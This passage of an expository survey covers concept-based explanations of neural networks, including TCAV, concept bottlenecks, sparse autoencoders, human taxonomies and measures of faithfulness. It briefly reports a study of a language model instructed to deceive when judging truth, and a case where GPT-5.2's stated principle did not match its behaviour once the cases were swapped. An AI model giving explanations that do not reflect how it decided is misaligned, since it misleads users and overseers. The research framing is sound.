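# Explaining AI models in human categories: concept hierarchies and faithfulness to what the model computes

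## Concepts, taxonomies and explanations of neural networks

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "zebra", through a long series of arithmetic steps. A training procedure adjusts these steps over many examples until the outputs are mostly right, so even the network's makers are unsure why a given photograph gets a given label. Interpretability research tries to find out. One branch explains networks in terms of concepts, which are categories and properties, such as "dog" or "striped", that can apply to many inputs and that people already have words for. Some of these explanations also arrange the concepts from general to specific, following a human taxonomy, which is a published hierarchy of concepts such as the dictionary WordNet or the International Classification of Diseases. These explanations are easy to read, but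 they may not be faithful to (accurately describe) what the network computes, because the network may group inputs differently from the taxonomy.

### Activations, pixels and neurons

An image classifier is a network that assigns each photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. When it labels a photograph "zebra", the photograph enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before and puts out one number. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for a given input. A layer of 500 neurons turns each photograph into a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a 500-dimensional space. The last layer produces a score for every class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

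A common way to explain the label is to highlight the pixels that mattered. A saliency map does this by estimating, for each pixel, how much the zebra score would change if the pixel changed slightly. But highlighted pixels are ambiguous. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of a red sports car that a model tags as "positive". The highlighted pixels cover the car, but a reader cannot tell from them whether the tag depends on the presence of a car, its colour or its sportiness. Similarly, a highlighted patch on a zebra's flank could reflect either the stripes or the horse-like body. Each map also covers only one photograph, so learning how the classifier treats zebras in general means going through many maps and generalising by eye.

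People are bad at judging from saliency maps what a classifier relied on. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. In some of the training sets, they replaced captions with random words. They then tested each classifier on pictures without captions to see whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at saliency maps for these classifiers and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. They got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The test covered only two kinds of saliency map, and a better kind might score higher, but it would still be a map of pixels and would not explain the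 red car.

A few neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes, but most neurons in a modern network are polysemantic, which means that they respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the leading hypothesis about why, called superposition. A network that has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons cannot give each concept its own neuron, but it can represent each one as a direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons' outputs. Every neuron then takes part in many combinations. The most frequent or important concepts may still get a dedicated neuron, so interpreting single neurons works sometimes, but not in general.

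### Concept vectors and TCAV

If concepts lie along directions, an analyst can look for the direction of "striped" and test how it affects the zebra score. This produces a concept-based explanation, which describes the model's behaviour in terms of concepts instead of pixels or neurons. Researchers define "concept" in different ways. According to *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), the most common definition in the field is a notion that natural language can describe, such as a WordNet entry. The set of concepts an explanation can use is its vocabulary.

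Kim and colleagues built on this idea with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. It is a post-hoc method, meaning that it explains an existing model that wasn't designed to be explainable, without changing it. To find a concept vector for "striped", the analyst collects perhaps thirty photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs them all through the network, and records the activations of one chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier, which finds a flat boundary between the striped activations and the random ones. The concept vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points to the striped side.

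In an invented example, the layer has only two neurons. The striped photographs produce activations scattered around (5, 4) and the random ones around (1, 1), in two round clouds of equal width. The boundary is then perpendicular to the line between the two centres, and the concept vector points along the difference between them, (4, 3). Scaled to length 1, it is *v* = (0.8, 0.6).

Now take a zebra photograph with activation (4, 3) and a zebra score of 5.00. Suppose that, near this point, the score rises by 2 for every unit added to the first neuron and falls by 1 for every unit added to the second. A step of 0.1 along *v* moves the activation to (4.08, 3.06) and the score to 5.00 + 2 × 0.08 − 1 × 0.06 = 5.10. The score went up by 0.10 over a step of 0.1, so the slope is +1.0. Kim and colleagues call this slope the conceptual sensitivity and write it as

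$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where *f(x)* is the activation for photograph *x*, *h* is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from it, and ∇*h* lists how fast the score changes with each neuron, here (2, −1). For another zebra photograph ∇*h* might be (0.5, −1). The slope is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and a push towards "striped" would lower the score.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive slope, meaning that a push towards "striped" raises their zebra score. If 170 out of 200 photographs have a positive slope, the TCAV score is 0.85. The TCAV score doesn't measure how much the push raises the zebra score, because it uses only the sign of each slope.

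The method produces a vector for any set of photographs, even unrelated ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of a widely used classifier, "dotted" had scored high for zebras but failed this test, while "striped" passed. The method also confirmed "red" for fire engines and, more troublingly, "female" for aprons. In a model that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, it gave a high score for the mild grade to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and the model did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones. A doctor could act on that explanation because it linked the error to a concept that doctors use.

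TCAV's weakness is that someone has to think of a concept, such as "striped", before it can be tested. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) objected that people may fail to choose the right concepts. They cut photographs into segments, grouped similar segments using the network's activations, and computed TCAV scores for the groups. For the class "basketball", the most important group was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. An analyst who tested only "ball" and "hoop" would have got plausible scores and missed the jerseys.

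### Concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders

A concept bottleneck model has concepts built into the network, so there is no need to search for them. It first predicts named concepts from the input, then makes its decision from those predictions alone. For example, it might predict "striped" and "has a mane" from a photograph, and then "zebra" from those two concepts. The idea goes back at least to 2009. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it for modern networks by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and training those neurons on human labels. One of its models identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour, and another graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical signs such as bone spurs. The best bottleneck version mislabelled 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, but did slightly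 better than the ordinary network on the knees. An advantage of the design is that users can correct the predicted concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact in the image, they can change that value and the model recomputes the grade. The original design needs training images with concept labels, which are expensive. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes versions that don't need these labels. In these, a language model lists the concepts and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, scores each image against the list. Other versions arrange the concepts in a hierarchy.

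A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller model that learns features from an existing network's activations without predefined concepts. An encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list *h* in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder reconstructs *x* from *h*. The entries of *h* are the features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard training objective, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁, where *x̂* is the reconstructed activation. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second pushes the entries of *h* towards zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found by automated scoring that such features were easier to interpret than directions found by other methods, and researchers have since applied the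 technique to images. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports one for a small image network with 16,384 features, of which only 16 may be active at a time. A zebra photograph would be encoded as 16 numbered features, each unnamed until someone looks at the images that activate it most and suggests a name. Some features are hard to name. When Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to an aircraft classifier, several features matched recognisable parts of a plane, but others still mixed unrelated things. Some later designs arrange the features in a hierarchy.

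### Human taxonomies

The basic link between concepts in a taxonomy is the is-a relation: an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. The more general concept is the parent and the more specific one is the child. The relation is transitive, so an owl is also an animal, and it runs in only one direction. Whatever is true of the parent should also be true of the child, which has something more that distinguishes it from its siblings. Part-whole relations are different, because a beak is part of a bird, not a kind of bird. The hierarchy is a tree if every concept has at most one parent, and a graph without cycles if some have several. In both cases, no concept can be its own ancestor.

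WordNet is the taxonomy of everyday things that AI researchers borrow most readily. Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began it in 1985 as a dictionary that people could search by concept instead of alphabetically. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) explains that its units are sets of synonyms, and that one set becomes the child of another if native speakers of English accept the sentence "An *x* is a (kind of) *y*". The links upward from "canary" lead through "finch", "passerine", "bird" and "vertebrate" to "animal". A noun usually has only one parent, so the noun hierarchy is close to a tree. The hierarchy records how English speakers talk, which may differ from how scientists classify things. For example, "tree" is a parent in WordNet, though botanists make little use of the word. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm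 that an ostrich is one, which is hard to explain if memory places both one link below "bird". Many psychologists therefore concluded that memory for nouns has some other structure. Miller and colleagues kept the hierarchy and argued that reaction times measure how people use words, not what the words mean.

The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which began in the 19th century as a short list of causes of death. Its purpose is counting, and WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)* lists death certificates, hospital payments and cancer registries among its uses. The tenth revision, ICD-10, has four levels. The code E70.0, for classical phenylketonuria, is under E70, disorders of aromatic amino-acid metabolism, which is under metabolic disorders, in the chapter on endocrine, nutritional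 and metabolic diseases. Every disease has exactly one place because, as *Rare diseases in ICD11* explains, a disease with two places might be counted twice.

Some diseases fit more than one category. A stroke involves the circulatory system and damages the nervous system, and Harrison, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *ICD-11*, remark that people sometimes hold strong views about where such a disease belongs. The eleventh revision, in force since 2022, therefore keeps two structures. The first is a graph of about 80,000 entries in which a disease may have many parents. Stomach cancer, for example, is a child of both the cancers and the gastrointestinal illnesses (Chute and Çelik, 2022, *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure*). The second is a tree for statistics, which the editors derive from the graph by choosing one parent for each disease. They can derive other trees for dermatologists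 or family doctors. Stroke was a circulatory disease in ICD-10 and is a neurological one in the main ICD-11 tree because the editors chose a different parent.

CIFAR-100, assembled by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, is a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. It has 100 classes in 20 superclasses of five classes each, and keeping the superclasses equal in size leads to some awkward groupings. Buses and trains belong to "vehicles 1", while streetcars are in "vehicles 2" with lawn-mowers and rockets. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky admits that mushrooms are not really fruit or vegetables and that bears are not really carnivores, although the superclasses place them there.

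CIFAR-100 groups whales with beavers and otters as "aquatic mammals", and sharks with trout as "fish". A person who knows some biology would do the same, because whales breathe air and nurse their young, but a photograph 32 pixels wide shows neither. The classifier receives a large grey shape in blue water, and its activations for whales may well be closer to those for sharks than to those for beavers. Lee and colleagues show a hierarchy of this sort, which researchers obtained by clustering concept vectors from the last layer of a small image network. The network grouped animals by the backgrounds they typically appear against, rather than by zoology as WordNet does. "It is an aquatic mammal" would then be a clear and familiar reason for the label "whale", but possibly not the model's reason. "It is one of the big grey things in the sea" might be more accurate, though that category has no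 common name. If a person groups whales with mammals and the model groups them with sharks, which grouping should the explanation use?

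## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

The choice of grouping for the whale depends on whether it matters more for the explanation to be convincing or accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew the distinction that most later work uses between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. Readability is separate from both. For a concept-based explanation, it is how easily a person can tell what each concept means.

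### Plausible, faithful and readable explanations

Explanations can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe models with an extra component that writes a sentence to justify each decision. The component learns from justifications that people wrote, so its sentences sound like human reasons, but it isn't trained to make them match how the model decided.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and added a corner square whose colour usually indicated the type of clothing. The classifiers they trained on these pictures came to rely on the square. "It's a shirt because the corner is red" would be a faithful and readable explanation of such a classifier, but hardly a plausible one. The researchers also trained classifiers to produce saliency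 maps that highlighted the clothes. Across several kinds of misleading cue, this increased the share of highlighting on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points. Accuracy on pictures where the cue was random rose by at most 1.6 points, so the explanations became much more plausible while the classifiers' behaviour changed little.

A faithful explanation may not be readable. For example, a complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody can read it. *FaCT* (2025) presents an image classifier that breaks each class score into contributions from concepts, but warns that people may be unable to interpret those concepts.

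Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that the judge wrongly takes to be the model's own. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers, half of them wrong, to very hard exam problems in science and mathematics. People who saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. People who also saw an explanation giving reasons for the answer accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. Each group had 25 people who each saw four wrong answers, so the rise for wrong answers amounts to about four judgements and is weak evidence. When the explanation gave reasons both for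 and against the answer, people accepted 46.9% of the wrong ones.

Participants in the study also rated the one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, more than any other kind, even though a different model had written them afterwards. They rated the answering model's own reasoning trace as helpful 56.5% of the time.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls this usefulness "utility". Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model produced its output.

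### Outputs, information and computation

An explanation can be faithful to a model's outputs, to the information in its activations, or to the computation that uses this information. Suppose that every zebra in a test set is striped and horse-shaped, and nothing else in the set is striped or horse-shaped. The rule "striped things are zebras" then gives the same labels as a network that relies only on body shape, so it is faithful to the network's outputs but not to its computation. The network's activations may also contain information about stripes, even though its labels don't depend on it. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness assume that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, which is false of the rule and the network here.

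Researchers test whether activations contain a concept by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. The linear classifier in TCAV is a probe. A concept is decodable if a probe predicts it well on new examples. Some probes for language models do well only by memorising words. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, researchers therefore also train probes on random labels for each word and check that they do much worse. Even when a probe passes this check, it shows only that the activations contain the information. For example, if a neuron outputs 10 for outdoor photographs and 0 for indoor ones, but the next layer multiplies that output by zero, a probe would decode "outdoors" perfectly even though the concept has no effect on any label.

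Testing whether the model uses a concept requires an intervention, in which researchers change the concept and check whether the output changes. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues did this by finding a concept's direction with a probe, removing that direction from the activations, and measuring how much worse the model performed. They found that how well a probe could decode a concept was a poor guide to how much the model's performance depended on it.

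Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between what probes could decode from a network and what the network used. The network counts black shapes on a grid and keeps a separate activation for each patch of the image. The researchers ran it on an image with shapes A and B, and again on the same image without B. They then copied the activation for A's patch from the first run into the second, at one layer, and let the network finish. A is in both images, but copying its activation in the middle layers changed the count from 1 to 2, even though probes could barely decode the count from such patches. In the last layers, probes decoded the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying their activations had no effect. The images were artificial and there was only one network, but the pattern held over 20 pairs of images. An analyst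 who relied on probes would have concluded that the network used information it ignored, and would have missed some that it used.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from a language model that was instructed to deceive when judging statements "True" or "False". The study examined a probe that detects whether a statement is true. It used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, then ranked them by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was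 narrower on statements that weren't used to choose the features, where removing shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

Interventions can also change the input. The causal concept effect is the change in a prediction when one concept changes and everything else stays the same, for example when an editor removes a zebra's stripes from a photograph. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) contrasts this effect with the sensitivity that TCAV measures, which is only correlational. If most of the striped photographs show animals on grass, TCAV's vector for "striped" may partly represent grass. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, estimates causal concept effects from pairs of texts, then checks whether an explanation ranks concepts in order of their effects.

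### Changing an activation and recording the output

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who could would already understand the model. They also argue that no simplified explanation will be faithful for every input, so researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness. One way to do this is to perturb activations.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, set out two ways to perturb an activation *a* along a concept vector *v*. The analyst can add a tiny amount ε of the concept or remove the concept completely:

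$$a' = a + \varepsilon v \qquad \text{or} \qquad a' = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

If *g* is the rest of the network, the faithfulness score is the average change in output over *n* activations:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\delta\big(g(a_t),\,g(a'_t)\big)$$

Here δ can be the change in the model's error, the difference between the two sets of output probabilities, or the change in the score of one class. If we add a little of the concept and measure the change in the predicted class's score, we get a measure similar to TCAV's sensitivity.

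The vector for "striped" in the earlier two-neuron example is *v* = (0.8, 0.6). If the zebra score is twice the first neuron's activation minus the second's, a photograph with activation (5, 2) scores 8. Its component along *v* is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and removing this leaves (5 − 4.16, 2 − 3.12) = (0.84, −1.12), which scores 2.8. The concept therefore contributes 8 − 2.8 = 5.2 to the photograph's zebra score.

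There are no known correct faithfulness scores to check against, so Li and colleagues validated their measures the way psychologists validate questionnaires. They took 100 neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder features from the middle layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and scored each one on ten batches of text. A reliable measure should give consistent scores across repetitions and batches, and the usual minimum for this consistency is 0.9. Of the seven faithfulness measures, only the one that added a little of the concept and recorded the model's error failed this test. The other six correlated with each other at about 0.5 on average. If they all measure faithfulness, they do so roughly, and which concept counts as more faithful depends partly on the choice of measure.

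Readability is easier to validate because people can judge it. Li and colleagues collected the words that activated each concept most and calculated how similar they were in meaning, using the cosine between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words):

$$\text{similarity}(i,j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{|e_i|\,|e_j|}$$

A feature that responded to "north", "west" and "east" scored near the top for readability, and one that responded to "task", "carbohydrates" and "musician" scored near the bottom. Three people also rated the concepts from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.70 for the words that a concept responds to, and at 0.80 for the words that it makes the model more likely to produce. A rival method that used GPT-4 to describe each concept reached 0.67 for the words that a concept responds to, but it cost about a dollar per concept and failed the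 reliability test. Faithfulness and readability scores correlated at only 0.0 to 0.3, so an analyst who selects readable concepts can't expect them to be faithful too.

Perturbation can produce activations that would never occur in practice, such as (0.84, −1.12) in the numerical example, since a neuron's output can't fall below zero in many networks. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that a network's response to such an activation may be poor evidence of how it treats real inputs. They add that there is no agreed way to delete one concept without affecting others.

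Deleting words from a language model's input causes similar problems. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note that models may still predict a review's sentiment after every word expressing sentiment is deleted, and that deleting a comma can change an answer.

### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja leave the activations alone and test whether the explanation contains enough to recover the model's output. This takes a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the output from the explanation alone. They define

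$$\text{Faith}(E) = \int d\big(\phi(x),\,s(E(x))\big)\,dx$$

where φ(*x*) is the model's output for input *x*, *E(x)* is the explanation, *s* is the surrogate and *d* is a measure of distance. In practice the integral becomes an average over test inputs. The result is an error, so lower is better.

The result depends heavily on the surrogate. The explanations in question list concepts, how strongly each is present in the input, and how important each is for each class. Kumar and Ahuja's surrogate multiplies presence by importance and adds up the products, which is roughly what a reader would do:

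$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,p_{i,k}$$

Here *p* is the presence of concept *k*, α is its importance for class *i*, and *ŷ* is the predicted score. An older surrogate, from a method called ICE, rebuilds the activation from the concepts and runs the network's own last layer on it, without using the importances.

Suppose a photograph has activation (4, 3), so its zebra score is 2 × 4 − 3 = 5. Explanation A lists "striped" (the first neuron) and "grassy" (the second), each with importance 1. Explanation B lists only "striped", with importance 1.25.

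| | Weighted sum | Error | Rebuilt activation | Its score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 | (4, 3) | 5 | 0 |
| Explanation B | 1.25 × 4 = 5 | 0 | (4, 0) | 8 | 3 |

B ranks first by the weighted sum, and A ranks first by the rebuilt activation. Grass lowers the zebra score, but a reader of A would conclude that grass raises it, and the rebuilding surrogate can't detect this error. B's perfect result may be luck, so the average has to cover many photographs.

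For *d*, Kumar and Ahuja use the average absolute error in the class scores, and also the error in the class probabilities *p*:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_x\sum_{i}|y_i-\hat{y}_i| \qquad \text{EMD} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_x\sum_{i}|p_i-\hat{p}_i|$$

with *N* inputs and *C* classes. The second measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of probability that the surrogate puts on the wrong classes.

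To validate the method, they made three explanations of an image classifier whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. One copied the weights of the classifier's last layer, so it was perfect. Another kept those concept vectors but had random importances, and the last had random vectors too. The error should rise from left to right in this table of probability errors:

| Surrogate | Perfect | Random importances | All random |
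|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt activation (ICE) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Trained network (ConceptSHAP) | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

The trained network, which comes from another earlier method, has a million adjustable parameters of its own and did best when the explanation was meaningless. With a different training objective, it scored 0.883 in all three cases. The weighted sum was bound to score zero on the perfect explanation because the last layer is also a weighted sum, so this result is less informative than the other surrogates' failure to detect random importances.

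Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that find concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. The probability error ranged from 0.195 for a sparse autoencoder to 0.932 for the worst method. The sparse autoencoder's surrogate chose the same top class as the classifier 99.2% of the time but still misplaced about a fifth of the probability. On a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, its surrogate was off by 3.67 years on average, and another method's was off by 32.6 years.

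They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The measure may understate the faithfulness of methods that look for concepts separately in each class's photographs, because it also counts errors on all the other classes. It applies only to the last layer and can't detect concept leakage, where a concept's score carries information besides the concept.

### Predicting what the model will do next

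A good explanation should also help with cases that it doesn't cover. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation is one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In their test, a language model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. Another language model, the observer, predicts the first one's answer for a real patient who differs in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

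$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where *A* is the observer's accuracy. If an explanation raises accuracy from 76% to 84%, the result is 0.08 / 0.24, or 33%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics, the result ranged from 11% to 37%. However, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight into four men and swerving into four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men.

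The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The result fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could supply without access to the first one's computation, such as the relevance of age to heart disease. When a model behaves sensibly, a merely plausible explanation will predict its behavior quite well. Only the difference, 4.2 points for the GPT-5 family and 1.8 for Gemma 3, is evidence that the explanations contain information specific to the model.

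*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to explanations based on concepts instead of free text. A language model, standing in for the human user, receives a description of the task, the important concepts and some of the classifier's decisions, then predicts new decisions without further explanations. This made it possible to rank methods across thousands of set-ups, which would be impractical with human participants.

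*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on what such rankings mean. On several datasets, the stand-in user matched over 70% of the classifier's decisions when it had seen only the names of the classes. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a stand-in that always gave the right answer would have matched it only 50% of the time. The stand-in was solving the task itself and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier, and explanations added little to its score. Replacing the class names with "Class 0" and "Class 1" prevented this shortcut but created another. A dummy explanation that just named the predicted class, such as "surgeon", scored higher than every real method because it revealed which class each number stood for.

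Explanations helped most with hard distinctions between emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the stand-in guessed poorly without them. The whale classifier would be a good subject for this test for the same reason. An observer relying on zoology would expect it to confuse whales with otters, and would need a faithful explanation to predict that it confuses whales with sharks.

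## Should explanations use the categories people already have?

Explaining the whale classifier in familiar terms could mean reusing only human concepts, such as "whale", "grey" and "sea", or also reusing the way people arrange them, in which a whale is a mammal. The explanation "the model groups whales with sharks" uses familiar concepts but departs from the human arrangement, since zoologists put the two animals in separate groups.

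### The case for familiar categories

People want explanations so that they can predict what a model will do, check its decisions and act on them. The argument for reusing existing categories is that people do these things best with categories they already know. If the categories come from a published taxonomy, anyone can look them up and audit the explanation. Models that learned from human text and labels have also probably picked up much of the same structure, so familiar categories should be fairly accurate too.

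Familiar words serve the purpose of an explanation only if they are also faithful to what the model computes. For example, a radiologist who corrects the value for "bone spur" in a concept bottleneck model assumes that the value stands for bone spurs. If it also reflects the patient's age, the correction changes more than the radiologist intended.

There is good evidence that familiar categories help. The psychologist Rosch (1978) argued that category systems exist to give the most information for the least mental effort. The doctors in the TCAV study could use "aneurysm" immediately because they knew what one was. But they once had to learn the word, and people can also learn new concepts from machines, as four chess champions did from the program AlphaZero. Learning new concepts may be reasonable for an engineer who works with a model every day but too much to ask of a patient reading about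 a single diagnosis.

Public definitions, such as the ICD's definitions of disease codes, give auditors limited help because they don't establish what a direction in a network's activations means. Two analysts can train vectors on different photographs and label both "striped". An auditor would need the photographs and test results as well as the definition. An unfamiliar concept could be just as open to audit if its makers published the same material.

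*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely language models' categories match people's. It took 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments, such as "chair" in "furniture", and grouped the same items by their embeddings in more than 40 language models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories, the groups scored about 0.55 at the best-matching layers. The models were much worse at reproducing people's judgments of how typical each item is of its category. For most models, the similarity between the embeddings of an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird", correlated with human ratings at less than 0.2.

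The category "bird" therefore covers roughly the right things in these models, but a person who pictures a robin might misjudge which birds are most central to the category in a model. Comparing the embeddings of single words is a crude test, and the models may represent typicality in some other way.

### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines share some concepts but each have others that the other lacks. Kim had earlier helped to make explanations in human vocabulary popular by leading the work on TCAV. Familiar words should work for the shared concepts. The concepts that only machines have might include whatever pattern led AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, to its 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, and nobody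 has yet identified the general idea behind it.

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that people and models share concepts, because they expect a careful look at any apparent match to reveal differences. Taken literally, that would mean no concepts are shared, so it makes more sense to treat sharing as a matter of degree. Suppose people call 100 photographs "striped", and a model's feature responds to 90 of them and to 30 photographs of fences. "Striped" is then right for 90 of the 120 photographs that activate the feature, and the feature misses ten striped photographs. The label may be accurate enough for searching a photo album, but not for explaining why the model classified a horse behind a fence as a zebra.

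Familiar words also make such differences easy to overlook. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model that correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues find the label understandable but would write "sentiment" with a subscript *M*, as a reminder that the concept is the machine's and probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. Someone who sees the plain word may check a few enthusiastic reviews without testing a sarcastic one.

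The worry is reasonable because people want to find human-like things in networks. But the paper's experiments don't test whether a new label makes researchers more careful, and a subscript is easy to ignore once people are used to it. Trying the sarcastic review would guard against the bias whatever the unit is called.

Hewitt and colleagues also answer four rival views. The most optimistic is that larger models will close the gap on their own, because the overlap has grown with every improvement so far. They reply that adversarial inputs, where a meaningless change to a prompt drastically changes the response, will probably persist, and that superhuman models will widen the gap because people don't yet know how to do what those models do. Both points count against complete convergence, but reusing human categories requires only enough convergence for the task at hand. Superhuman performance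 also doesn't always require alien concepts, since a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic using operations that children learn at school.

Others think existing words are enough, because a longer phrase can describe any new concept. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this, but object that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, whereas a short word like "house" combines easily, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This argument shows only that new words are convenient, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Convenience matters for a concept that comes up constantly. "Big grey thing in the sea" would do for one report on the whale classifier, but an engineer who debugged the classifier every day would soon want a name. The phrase might also describe the concept inaccurately, and coining a name wouldn't fix that.

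Some researchers would prefer an exhaustive map of a model's circuits and features. Others object that such maps become impractical as models grow, and that biologists have the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* but still don't understand the worm. These objections show that people need summaries, but the summaries could still use ordinary words.

Hewitt and colleagues are right that every usable account of a network leaves something out. They question the remaining view, that understanding a network should involve no abstraction at all, by asking which level would be exact, since a network consists of layers, units, code and ultimately the atoms in a chip. But what an account leaves out may affect the decision, so any small set of concepts, old or new, needs a test of how much of the model's computation it captures. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that new words don't solve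 the problem of faithfulness.

### Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) offers a better argument for convergence than the trend in performance. It suggests that the physical world favours certain concepts. According to this hypothesis, a short summary of a system usually contains everything about it that matters far away, people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and many kinds of mind will learn them. For example, a gear has a vast number of atoms, but its rotation angle is all you need to predict the rest of the gearbox. If the hypothesis is right, a model that learned to predict gearboxes would learn about rotation angles even if nobody taught it the term.

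Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is certain to carry over from one mind to another. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain the connection between them with different hidden variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. Alice's variable is a natural latent if

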